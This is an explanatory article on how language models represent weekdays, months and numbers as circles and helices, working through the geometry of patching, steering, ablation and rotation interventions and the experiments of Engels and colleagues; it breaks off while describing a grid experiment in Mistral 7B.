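# Linear patching of circular and helical representations of days, months and numbers in language models

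## Days, months and numbers as points in a model's activations

Language models turn text into lists of several thousand numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. In the models that researchers have examined, the points for the seven weekdays lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. The twelve months lie on a separate circle, and integers lie along a helix, a curve that winds around an axis as it advances. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a trained network's internals produce its output, test whether such a shape matters by overwriting some of the numbers while the model runs and observing how the output changes. Many of the standard overwrites move a point along a straight line, so they can't follow the curve of a circle.

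### Reading the activations

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave several models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of weekday and duration from one to seven days. A model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (here about one per word), and passes them through a stack of layers. Mistral 7B, one of the models in the study, has 32 layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of 4,096 numbers, called the activation.

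Each layer adds two outputs to the activation it receives, as Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) write out in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on a single position. The running sum at a token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final token, "is", into a probability for every possible next token, and a model that does the arithmetic correctly gives "Wednesday" the highest probability. Information about the starting day therefore has to travel from the position of "Monday" to the position of "is".

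Points in 4,096 dimensions can't be viewed directly, so researchers usually apply principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the points along two of these components gives a two-dimensional plot. A linear subspace is a line or plane through the origin, or its flat counterpart in more dimensions. When Engels and colleagues plotted the activations at the weekday token along the top two components, they saw a circle at many layers, but not all.

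PCA ranks directions by variance, so a circle may not lie in the first two components. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fed Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" and found that the first component tracked the clock time. The weekday circle lay in the plane of the second and third components, where differences between weekdays made up 96% of the variance. A plot of only the first two components would have shown the circle edge-on.

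Single activations also contain a lot of information besides the day, such as traces of the word "Two" earlier in the sentence. Researchers average this out by taking a centroid, the mean activation over all prompts that share a value. The centroid depends on which value the prompts share. Gupta and colleagues average over prompts that name the same day. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) average over prompts with the same answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards the centroid for Wednesday.

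### The circle and the helix

The idealised version of the weekday circle is a short formula. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, or the months from January = 0 to December = 11, and let m be the length of the cycle, 7 or 12. Then

k ↦ (cos 2πk/m, sin 2πk/m)

sends each value to a point on a circle of radius 1. Monday goes to (1, 0), Tuesday to about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday to about (0.62, −0.78). Successive weekdays are 51.4° apart and successive months 30°. Sunday ends up exactly as far from Monday as Tuesday does, about 0.87, while Thursday and Friday are the farthest days from Monday, at 1.95. On a number line Sunday would be six steps away.

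Inside a model the circle occupies only a small part of the activation. One can picture an activation at the word "Monday" as

h = c + r (cos θ · u + sin θ · v) + everything else,

where c is the centre of the circle, r its radius, θ the angle for the day, and u and v two perpendicular directions that span the plane of the circle. Real centroids fit this only approximately: the gaps between neighbouring days that Gupta and colleagues measured ran from 44° to 60°.

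With this layout, a model could add two days by rotating 102.9° from any starting day, with no special rule for the end of the week. But a model doesn't necessarily calculate this way. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds in base 10 instead.

The circle plausibly comes from patterns in the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, point out that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them, and prove that this kind of symmetry governs the geometry in word-embedding models. If the circle does come from the text, it should appear in many models, and it does. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*,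 compared several candidate shapes for calendar dates in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. A circle fitted best when the question was about the order of the dates, but separate clusters fitted better when it was about seasons, so the shape depends partly on the task.

Numbers don't start again after a last value, as days and months do, but their written form does repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the activations for integers in three models as a line combined with several circles of fixed period. The numbers 3, 13 and 23 share an angle on a circle of period 10, and the coordinate along the line, which grows with the number, helps to tell them apart. A line plus one circle is an ordinary helix, like a coil spring, but the version with several circles is also called a helix.

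### How the circles came to light

Engels and colleagues built a search based on sparse autoencoders to find shapes of this kind without first choosing a concept, such as weekdays, to plot. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary.

They argue that this should work because of how training spreads dictionary vectors around a circle. Two vectors are enough to span the circle's plane, but then most points on the circle need both, and training penalises every vector in use. If the dictionary has room to spare, the autoencoder does better with many vectors that point to different places around the circle, only a few of them active at a time. In their test on an artificial circle, an autoencoder with ten dictionary vectors spread them around the rim. Vectors in the same plane tend to have close neighbours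 in direction, so grouping the dictionary by direction should put a circle's vectors into one cluster. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) later distinguished two ways for an autoencoder to capture a curved shape: with a compact group of vectors that together span it, or with a larger set that tiles it piece by piece.

The researchers sorted roughly 25,000 dictionary elements from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. They then rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time and plotted them with PCA. They inspected about 500 of the clusters by eye and found one for days of the week, one for months and one for years of the twentieth century, each laid out in order around a circle. For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a simpler clustering method produced about 2,700 clusters from a dictionary of 65,536 elements. The researchers looked through some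 2,000 of these and again found days and months in calendar order. A few other words also appeared, with "winter" between December and January and "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday.

The search found little else. In Mistral 7B, the authors saw no other shape that was clearly of this type, and they say they do not know whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them. The search is therefore good evidence that the circles exist, because the autoencoder was not set up to look for days or months, but it is poor evidence that circles are common.

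The plots usually show the second and third components, omitting the first because it is what Engels and colleagues call an "intensity" direction. Points further along this direction also lie further from the centre of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the shape is perhaps better pictured as a cone, with the angle around its axis giving the day.

### Two meanings of "linear"

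Whether circular and helical representations count against the idea that models represent concepts "linearly" depends on what "linearly" means. The linear representation hypothesis has long been a working assumption of the field. In its older form, it held both that each concept corresponds to a single direction in activation space and that an activation is a sum of such directions.

The weekday circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a plane, which is a two-dimensional linear subspace. A linear map can read off the cosine and sine, and adding a vector in the plane can move a point from one day to another. But the circle is not linear in the sense of lying along a single direction. Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, 0.62, along the cosine axis. Tilting the axis separates them but interleaves days from the two sides of the circle, and no axis gives the calendar order with Sunday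 next to Monday. Engels and colleagues use this second sense of "linear" in their paper's title and accept the first in a footnote.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, conceded that his team's earlier definition had combined separate claims. He considers the deeper claim to be that features add up and that a stronger feature is a longer vector. A circle can meet that condition, with each point on it lying on a ray from the origin that represents one day at different strengths. Together the rays form a cone. Monday still has its own direction, so a tool that tests only for Monday can find it.

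A two-dimensional shape might just be two ordinary features plotted together, so Engels and colleagues require a feature to be irreducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Their example of independent parts is latitude and longitude. A town's longitude is hard to predict from its latitude, so a map of towns is two features. The coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other, since the sine must be 0 if the cosine is 1, and no rotation of the axes removes this dependence.

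Real activations meet such a definition only to a degree, so the paper turns it into two scores. When 1,000 GPT-2 clusters were ranked by the product of these scores, the clusters for weekdays, years and months, which people had already picked out by eye, came 9th, 15th and 28th. However, the scores are purely statistical, and a model could contain an irreducible circle without using it.

### Overwriting an activation

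GPT-2 has circular representations of weekdays and months, but it may not use them to answer questions about dates. It correctly answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 similar questions about months, which is about what guessing would give. Researchers have to change a representation to learn whether it affects the output.

The basic method is patching. Researchers run the model on "Two days from Friday is" and store the activation at "Friday" in some layer. They then run it on "Two days from Monday is" and replace the activation at "Monday" in the same layer with the stored one. If the answer changes from "Wednesday" to "Sunday", the stored activation carried the starting day. This shows where the model represents the day but not how, because the patch replaces all 4,096 numbers in the activation at once.

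A subspace swap is more selective. It replaces only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen linear subspace. In the notation of Feucht and colleagues, with h_o the activation in the original run and h_c the one from the other run,

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o).

The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, so Rᵀh gives the coordinates of an activation h within it. The formula replaces these coordinates with those from the other run and leaves the part of h perpendicular to the subspace unchanged. If the subspace is the plane of the weekday circle, R has two columns.

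*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes learning R with a method called distributed alignment search (DAS). The analyst first states a hypothesis about the calculation, for instance that the model holds a starting day and a duration and adds them. Suppose the original prompt is "Two days from Monday is" (answer "Wednesday") and the other is "Three days from Friday is" (answer "Monday"). If a swap at the final token replaces only the starting day, the model should answer "Sunday", two days from Friday. DAS keeps the model frozen and adjusts R by gradient descent over many such pairs so that the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible. The share of swaps that do so is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

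Learning the subspace can greatly increase the IIA. On a small network that judged whether two pairs of objects stood in the same relation (both equal or both unequal), DAS reached an IIA of 100%, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached at most 60%. But DAS can also find structure that a network hasn't learned. Geiger and colleagues found that it could raise the IIA even on untrained networks that performed at chance, once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A high IIA also shows only that swapping the subspace has the predicted effect, not whether the points inside it form a circle, a line or seven scattered clusters.

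Steering needs no second run. The analyst takes a vector, commonly the difference between two centroids, multiplies it by a number that sets the strength, and adds the result to the activation. If the vector is the Friday centroid minus the Monday centroid, a strength of 1 moves the Monday centroid exactly onto the Friday centroid, and a strength between 0 and 1 moves it to a point on the straight line between them. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this practice to the linear representation hypothesis: if a concept is a direction, then moving further in that direction means more of the concept. That makes sense for a quantity such as how polite a reply is, but Friday is not a larger amount of anything than Monday, and the days between them lie along an arc.

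## Where straight-line moves and partial swaps land

If the days sit exactly on the ideal circle of radius 1, we can use trigonometry to calculate where each of these overwrites puts a point. These positions are calculated for that circle, not measured in a model, and they don't show what a model does with a point there. Radius here means distance from the circle's centre c, in units of r, not distance from the origin of the activation space.

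### Moving along a chord

Steering from one centroid to another is a case of linear interpolation, which Wurgaft and colleagues write as

(1 − t)h₀ + t h₁,

where h₀ and h₁ are the two activations and t runs from 0 to 1. Every coordinate moves at constant speed, so the part in the plane of the circle travels along the chord, the straight segment between the two days.

Let p and q be two points on the unit circle, an angle φ apart. Their dot product is cos φ, so the squared radius of the interpolated point is

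|(1 − t)p + tq|² = (1 − t)² + t² + 2t(1 − t) cos φ = 1 − 4t(1 − t) sin²(φ/2).

The subtracted term is largest at t = 1/2, where the radius is cos(φ/2). Two values k steps apart in a cycle of length m differ in angle by 2πk/m, so the midpoint of their chord has radius cos(πk/m).

| Steps apart | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 4 | – | 0.50 |
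| 5 | – | 0.26 |
| 6 | – | 0 |

The chord between neighbouring values stays close to the circle, even if the days are as unevenly spaced as Gupta and colleagues found. Their gaps of 44° to 60° put the chords' midpoints at 0.87 to 0.93 of the circle's radius. Chords between values that are far apart pass much further inside the circle, which causes problems.

Take the chord from Monday to Thursday, which are 154.3° apart. It does pass the days in between, in the sense that its angle sweeps through theirs in the right order. A point on the chord has angle θ, measured from Monday, when

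t = sin θ / (sin θ + sin(φ − θ)).

This gives Tuesday's exact angle at 44.5% of the way and Wednesday's at 55.5%. Since every day is equally far from the centre, the day nearest to any point is the one closest in angle. Monday is nearest for the first 36% of the move, Tuesday from there to the halfway mark, Wednesday up to about 64%, and Thursday for the rest. Tuesday and Wednesday are therefore nearest for only 29% of the chord, compared with the middle two thirds of a constant-speed walk around the arc.

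Throughout that 29%, the radius is between 0.22 and 0.36. At the midpoint, the distances to the seven days range from 0.81 to 1.22, compared with 0.45 to 2 for a point at the same angle on the circle. An analyst who converted the two coordinates to an angle and discarded the radius would see four days pass in order but miss how little the distances to the days differ near the midpoint.

January and July are directly opposite each other, so a point moving in a straight line from one to the other never takes the angle of any month in between. It keeps January's angle until it reaches the centre, where it has no angle, and then has July's.

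Points like these are off-curve, meaning they don't lie on the curve through the days. That alone doesn't show that a model never produces them, or that it handles them badly. Wurgaft and colleagues measured what the model does along such a straight path, which they describe as cutting "through the manifold's interior". By "manifold" they mean the curve they fitted through the centroids.

### Averages and mean ablation

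The midpoint of a chord is the average of its two endpoints, and averages of more points behave similarly. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (Kulkarni, 2026), an introduction to statistics for angles, treats each point as an arrow from the centre and averages the arrows. The length of the average arrow, called the mean resultant length, is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and 0 if they cancel out.

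Averaging arrows usually gives a sensible direction. Compass headings of 1° and 359° average to due north, though the plain average of the two numbers is 180°, due south. But averaging arrows that point in different directions gives a shorter arrow. Sunday, Monday and Tuesday average to Monday's angle, but at radius 0.75 instead of 1. Arrows at 0° and 180° cancel completely, and Kulkarni warns that software should not report a direction for them.

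The centroid for a single day stays close to the circle. If the activations for Monday were spread evenly up to 10° either side of their middle, their average would still lie at 0.995 of the circle's radius. But the average over all seven days is the centre of the circle, because a turn of 51.4° moves each day onto the next and so leaves the average unchanged, and the centre is the only point that this turn leaves in place.

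This matters for ablation, in which researchers replace part of a model's activity with something uninformative to see whether that part was needed. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares several replacements. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the mean activation over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses the activation from another prompt. The paper favours mean and resample ablation because both keep the model closer to its usual activations.

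Resampling the whole activation lands on a random day on the circle. Mean ablation lands at the centre if the prompts cover the days evenly. The centre is a full radius from every day, but it favours none of them, which is the purpose of an ablation. Prompts that mention only Monday to Friday average to a point at Wednesday's angle, 0.36 of the radius from the centre, so using their mean to delete the day would leave a weak Wednesday signal. Zero ablation could land anywhere relative to the circle, because the centre c need not coincide with the origin.

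A network can compute with points inside the circle, even though they don't correspond to any day. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, so that sums start again from 0 after 58. Some of these networks represented each number as a point on a circle, averaged the points for the two inputs a and b, and computed the answer from the average. The direction of the average depends on a + b, which is what the network needs. Its length is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, where w is the angle between successive numbers, which is the chord formula again.

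The method has the weakness the formula predicts. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, as do 2 and 8, and 3 and 9, although the three sums differ. When the researchers reduced one such network to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8% overall and zero for inputs certain distances apart. With three circles, which fail on different pairs, accuracy was 91.4%. So some networks can use points inside a circle. Only experiments can settle whether a language model uses points inside its weekday circle.

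### One coordinate or both

A swap takes its values from a natural activation, but it is safer than interpolating only if it copies enough of them. Suppose an analyst wants to turn Monday, at (1, 0), into Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43). Copying only Thursday's first coordinate gives (−0.90, 0), at an angle of 180° and radius 0.90. This is midway in angle between Thursday and Friday, which have the same first coordinate and opposite second coordinates. Copying only Thursday's second coordinate gives (1, 0.43), which is outside the circle at radius 1.09 and, at an angle of 23.5°, still nearest to Monday.

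These cases are typical of the 42 ways to choose a starting day and a different target day. With the axes placed as they are here, swapping either coordinate moves the point off the circle in 36 of them. In the other six, the two days share a first coordinate, so swapping the first coordinate changes nothing and swapping the second reaches the target exactly, as when it turns Tuesday into Sunday.

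That count depends entirely on where the axes point. On an ideal circle, seven evenly spaced points vary equally in every direction of their plane, so principal component analysis has no basis for choosing one pair of axes over another. On real activations, it returns two axes within the plane, but small irregularities in the data determine their directions.

A one-coordinate swap can look perfect if the axis suits the pair of days being tested. If the axis runs parallel to the chord from Monday to Thursday, the two days differ only along that axis, and the swap lands exactly on Thursday. The same axis works for Tuesday and Wednesday and for Friday and Sunday, whose chords are parallel to it, but it fails for the other 18 of the 21 pairs. An analyst who trained a one-dimensional subspace on Monday and Thursday alone could therefore get a perfect result and wrongly conclude that the day of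 the week lies along a line.

Swapping the whole plane avoids these problems. Both of Thursday's coordinates replace both of Monday's, and the result is Thursday's point, (−0.90, 0.43). The choice of axes no longer matters, since any two perpendicular axes in the plane give the same swap. The swap also works even though the subspace is flat and the circle is curved, because the circle lies inside the plane. Both coordinates come from the same activation, which the model produced, so they must be consistent with each other.

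The swapped-in plane coordinates may not fit the rest of the activation, which still comes from the Monday run. For example, Engels and colleagues suggested a cone whose "intensity" axis lies outside the plane. Suppose the Monday activation has intensity 2 and radius 2, and the Thursday activation has intensity 1 and radius 1. After the swap, the activation has intensity 2 and radius 1. It points directly at Thursday but is no longer on the cone.

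### Which shapes survive a swap

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove a general version of the one-coordinate result. They suppose that the natural activations for some class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two of these activations, c + u and c + v, and build a patched one from the first coordinate of the first and the second coordinate of the second. Its displacement from the centre is (u₁, v₂), so its squared distance from the centre is

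u₁² + v₂².

The patched point is outside the disc whenever its squared distance from the centre exceeds r². The paper shows that this can happen with the example u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), measured from the centre. Both activations lie on the rim, but the patched point is (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, or about 41% farther out than the rim.

On the circle of months, January is at (1, 0) and April is a quarter-turn away at (0, 1). Combining January's first coordinate with April's second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at radius 1.41 and midway in angle between February and March. Combining April's first coordinate with January's second gives (0, 0), the centre.

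The proposition guarantees only that some coordinate swaps will leave the disc if the analyst tries enough pairs. If the activations are spread evenly over the disc and the analyst picks pairs at random, the share of swaps that leave is 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9.5%. On a bare circle, a swap between two random points almost always leaves the circle, because the patched point can fall inside it as well as outside and would have to land at exactly the right distance from the center to stay on it.

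In an appendix, Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between members of a set always gives another member exactly when the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Such a set is the product of its projections onto the axes. If a set already contains every combination, a swap can't produce a new one. Conversely, any combination of values that occur in the set can be built by starting from a member with the right first coordinate and swapping in each remaining coordinate from a member that has the right value there. If every swap stays in the set, the finished combination must be in the set as well.

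Among convex sets, which contain the straight segment between any two of their points, only boxes aligned with the axes pass this test. A circle isn't convex, but the general result still covers it. The circle's projections onto the axes are two intervals, and their product is the full square around the circle, including the corners. The seven weekdays have four different first coordinates and seven different second ones, so swaps between days can reach 28 combinations, only seven of which are days.

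The requirement closely resembles Engels and colleagues' test for a reducible feature. If two coordinates were statistically independent, any value of one could occur with any value of the other, so swapping one of them would not create a new combination.

The proof also works for blocks of coordinates. If the first block is the plane of the circle and the second is the rest of the activation, swapping the whole plane is guaranteed to give a natural activation only if every position in the plane can occur with every state of the rest. The cone fails this condition. The representation of an integer can also fail it, because replacing only some of its circles may give a combination that no number has. Grant and colleagues describe such a case, where two subspaces vary together and swapping one of them pairs values that never occurred together.

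In that example, the new pairing leaves the output unchanged, and they count it as harmless, unlike pernicious cases, which switch on parts of the network that are normally inactive. A follow-up, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), tests detectors for pernicious cases.

### Adding a vector or turning the circle

Goodfire, an interpretability company, points out in its post *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* that a fixed steering vector suits a concept that lies on a straight line. When the days lie on a circle, no single vector can move every day exactly to the next. If a vector v did, adding it seven times would bring Monday back to Monday, so 7v would be zero, and v would be too.

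The two-step version of this argument is familiar from work on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng et al., 2019) considers models that represent a relation such as marriage as a vector to add to one person's point to reach the spouse's. Marriage holds in both directions, so adding the vector twice must lead back to the start, which forces the vector to be zero. *RotatE* instead represents relations as rotations, with a half-turn for a symmetric relation.

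Perhaps a vector could still be roughly right for most days. By the usual measure of squared error, it can't. Write dₖ for the step from day k to the next. The seven steps sum to zero, because together they lead once around the week. The total squared error of a single vector v is therefore

Σ|dₖ − v|² = Σ|dₖ|² + 7|v|²,

which is smallest when v is zero. The best single "add one day" vector is the one that leaves every day where it is.

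A vector that is exact for one day shows what goes wrong elsewhere. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to each day in turn gives these results:

| Starting day | Lands at | Radius | Nearest day | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (0.62, 0.78) | 1.00 | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | (0.25, 1.56) | 1.58 | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | (−0.60, 1.76) | 1.86 | Wednesday | Thursday |
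| Thursday | (−1.28, 1.22) | 1.76 | Thursday | Friday |
| Friday | (−1.28, 0.35) | 1.32 | Thursday | Saturday |
| Saturday | (−0.60, −0.19) | 0.63 | Friday | Sunday |
| Sunday | (0.25, 0.00) | 0.25 | Monday | Monday |

The nearest day is correct when starting from Sunday, Monday or Tuesday. From Wednesday or Thursday, it is still the starting day, and from Friday or Saturday, it is the day before. Increasing the strength doesn't help. Starting from Monday, twice the vector gives the point in the Tuesday row, which is nearest to Wednesday but more than half a radius too far out. As the strength grows further, the angle approaches 115.7° but never passes it, so the point stays nearest to Wednesday and never reaches Thursday.

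Even a vector made for the right pair of days misplaces activations that start slightly off the first day's position. For example, adding the vector from Monday to Thursday to an activation at 10°, slightly past Monday in the direction of Tuesday, moves it to 146.5°, slightly before Thursday, at radius 1.10. This happens because the deviation keeps its direction in the plane, while the direction along the circle is different at Thursday.

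The operation that does add a day is a rotation. For a circle centred on the origin of its plane, it multiplies the two coordinates (x, y) by a fixed matrix:

(x, y) ↦ (x cos α − y sin α, x sin α + y cos α), with α = 2π/m.

This rotation is a linear map, so linear algebra can handle the task, but it isn't a translation because the displacement depends on the starting point. If the circle is centred at a point c other than the origin, one subtracts c before rotating and adds it back afterwards. On the uneven circle that Gupta and colleagues measured, a turn of 51.4° would miss the next day by at most 8.4°, well short of halfway to any other day.

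Rotation also has an advantage over the whole-plane swap because it keeps each activation's own radius, so on an ideal cone it moves a point around the axis without leaving the surface. *Angular Steering* (2025) proposes the same operation as a general way to steer a model's behaviour. It rotates activations in a plane chosen for a behaviour rather than for days or months, and leaves the directions outside that plane unchanged.

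The matrix is fixed only as long as the number of days to add is fixed. In "Two days from Monday is", both the day and the duration vary from prompt to prompt. If the duration also has a point on a circle, (x₃, x₄), and the day is at (x₁, x₂), then the formula for adding the two angles, which *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives for addition in a cycle, is

(x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃).

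This is linear in either input when the other is held constant. When both vary, it multiplies them together, which no linear map of the two inputs can do. Zhong and colleagues identify multiplication as the additional operation a network needs to add angles on the circle itself. Their averaging networks don't need it because they work inside the circle.

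## Writing a chosen day or month onto the circle

If a model reads the starting day from the circle, writing Friday's coordinates there should make it answer as if the prompt had said "Friday". Engels and colleagues tested this in the paper that reported the circles, first released as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024). They calculated the chosen day's ideal position and wrote it into the activation instead of copying coordinates from another run, so the model had to work with a point that no prompt had produced.

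### The prompts and the models' mistakes

The 49 weekday prompts open with "Let's do some day of the week math." before the question. The 144 month prompts pair each of the twelve months with each duration from one to twelve months. To score a model, the researchers took as its answer the day or month name with the highest logit, the raw score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities.

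| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 does no better than guessing, so the interventions use the other two models. Both fail when the same kind of sum is written in mathematical notation, as in "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡".

The paper lists every error, and the two models' errors follow different patterns. Mistral is right on all the weekday prompts with a duration of one or two days and wrong on all those with a duration of seven. In 13 of its 18 weekday errors and 17 of its 19 month errors, it names the day or month just before the correct one. Llama's weekday errors look more like a bias toward particular answers, since 18 of the 20 are "Tuesday" or "Thursday".

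These errors limit what any intervention can achieve. Even perfectly replacing Monday with Friday in "Seven days from Monday is" would produce a wrong answer, because Mistral also gets "Seven days from Friday is" wrong.

### Building the overwrite

The intervention changes the activation at the day or month token, in one layer at a time. First, the researchers use principal component analysis to reduce the activations at that position from 4,096 numbers to five, which guards against overfitting. With 4,096 adjustable weights for each output and only 49 prompts, a linear map could fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones.

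Next, they train a circular probe, a linear map from the five numbers to two. For each prompt, the two outputs should match the position of the starting day or month on the ideal circle of radius 1. They choose the probe's ten weights to minimise the total squared error.

The last step is the overwrite. Let h̄ be the average activation over all the prompts at that layer and position, W the matrix that extracts the five components, P the probe and z the ideal coordinates of the chosen day. The new activation is

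h* = h̄ + WᵀP⁺(z − PWh̄).

P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, turns a pair of coordinates into the shortest five-number vector that the probe maps to that pair, and Wᵀ turns that vector back into a full activation. The paper's printed formula subtracts h̄ from z, which can't be right, because h̄ has 4,096 numbers and z has two. Subtracting the probe's output for h̄ instead makes the sizes match and does what the text describes, since applying the probe to h* then gives exactly z. The subtracted term is probably small, because the prompts cover the seven days equally often and a probe that fits well should map their average to roughly (0, 0).

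To make Mistral treat Monday as Friday, for example, z is (−0.90, −0.43). The new activation keeps nothing from the original one at "Monday". It is the average h̄, which is the same for every prompt, plus a displacement within one plane. This also removes any information about the duration from that activation, but the model can still get it from the earlier token "Two", which the intervention doesn't change.

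The written points form a circle in the probe's coordinates, but they may form a slightly elongated ellipse in activation space because training doesn't force the probe to scale its two directions equally. An ideal Friday is therefore a point that the probe maps to Friday, and it may differ from the Friday centroid.

### Comparing it with other overwrites

The researchers wrote each of the six other days into each of the 49 weekday prompts and each of the eleven other months into each of the 144 month prompts. That makes 294 and 1,584 interventions for each model and layer. They ran three other overwrites at the same position for comparison:

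- replacing the top five principal components with those from a run on the other day, and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged
- replacing the whole activation with the one from the other run
- replacing the whole activation with the average h̄.

Their measure is the logit of the original correct answer minus the logit of the target answer, averaged over all the interventions. A negative value means success, because the target's logit is then higher on average than the original answer's. For some other measures in this literature, including one in the paper's appendix, higher values indicate greater success.

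The average would be zero if an intervention removed every trace of the starting day. The logits would then depend only on the duration, and since the average includes an intervention in each direction between any two days, their differences would cancel. A natural target for a successful intervention is the unaltered model's value with its sign reversed. By the same symmetry, the average would equal this target if replacing the whole activation made the model behave exactly as it does on the other prompt.

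In early layers, writing to the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, in both models and on both tasks. The authors consider the evidence strongest for weekdays. In layer 8 of Mistral, for example, the average logit difference on the weekday prompts was −2.58. A difference of that size makes the target answer about 13 times as probable as the original one. But the average doesn't show how often the target answer became more probable than the original, and a few large shifts could hide some failures.

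The most informative comparison is with overwriting the activation with the average h̄. This differs from the overwrite on the circle only in the probe's plane, so any difference in the model's answers must come from the two coordinates in that plane. Overwriting with h̄ alone removes the day. Adding a displacement in the plane supplies a new one, which the model uses nearly as well as a complete activation from another prompt. The two coordinates are therefore enough to specify the day at this position.

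Writing to the circle usually had a larger effect than swapping all five principal components. This result is harder to interpret, because the plane of the circle lies inside the space of those components. Swapping all five replaces the probe's entire input and, like any whole-plane swap, puts the point where a natural activation for the new day would be.

The two interventions treat the rest of the activation differently. After the five-component swap, the other 4,091 dimensions still come from the original prompt, so if they contain any information about Monday, it competes with the swapped-in Friday. The circular intervention replaces that information with an average. It therefore does better partly because it removes this competing information, and the result doesn't show that two coordinates hold more about the day than five. A fair test would treat the remaining dimensions the same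 way in both cases.

The researchers added the averaging because, they report, changing only the circle had a weaker effect. They suggest that the model also uses other parts of the activation to reach the answer. So the circle is enough to determine the answer when nothing else in the activation contradicts it, but it probably isn't the only place where the activation at "Monday" records the day. If someone deleted the circle and the model still answered correctly, that would not show that the circle has no role.

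### Why the effect stops halfway through the network

The effect of writing to the circle drops at around layers 15 to 17 of 32. By then, attention has copied the starting day to the final token, where the model produces its answer, so changing the day at its original position no longer changes the copy.

Engels and colleagues support this explanation by patching the outputs of single attention heads, which move information between positions. In both models and on both tasks, several of the heads with the strongest effects at the final token were in layers 15 to 18. On the weekday prompts, the starting day and the duration together explained at least 92% of the variance in these heads' outputs, and adding the answer raised that by at most two percentage points, so the heads were supplying the inputs to the sum before the model had computed it.

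Feucht and colleagues found similar timing in Llama-3.1-8B with a cruder method, replacing whole activations in 4,096 pairs of prompts. Patches at the day token lost their effect after layers 15 to 17. The duration reached the final token before the day did. When they patched the final token at layer 15, the model combined the new duration with the old day in 81% of cases. For example, a patch from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday" produced "Saturday".

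Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, checked the pattern by steering newer versions of Llama and Mistral, as well as Qwen 2.5 7B, on the same 144 month prompts. Adding the difference between two months' centroids at the month token shifted the models' preference towards the new answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. In the last third, the effective intervention was at the final token, using centroids grouped by the model's answer. The boundary is somewhat later than in Engels and colleagues' experiments, but the order is the same. A difference between centroids includes everything that distinguishes two months on average, so this experiment supports the account of where the month is used but does not show that the circle carries it.

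The circle remains after it stops affecting the answer. Feucht and colleagues could recover it at the day token throughout the network, and one of the plots Engels and colleagues used to illustrate it comes from layer 30 of Mistral, where writing a new day has practically no effect on the answer. A clear circle in a plot therefore doesn't show that the model will use it from that layer on.

The early overwrites on the circle change an input to the calculation, and the model could use that input in many ways. Their success therefore does not show what form the day takes after attention has moved it. At the final token of Llama-3.1-8B, the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for it until layers 22 to 25.

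### Inside and outside the circle

The main experiment writes only the seven or twelve ideal points. To test other positions in the plane, the researchers wrote each point of a grid into layer 5 of Mistral. The grid had 100 angles at each radius from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1, where radius 1 is the circle. They repeated this for durations of two, three, four and five days, with the rest of the activation set to its average as before, and recorded the weekday with the highest logit at each point.

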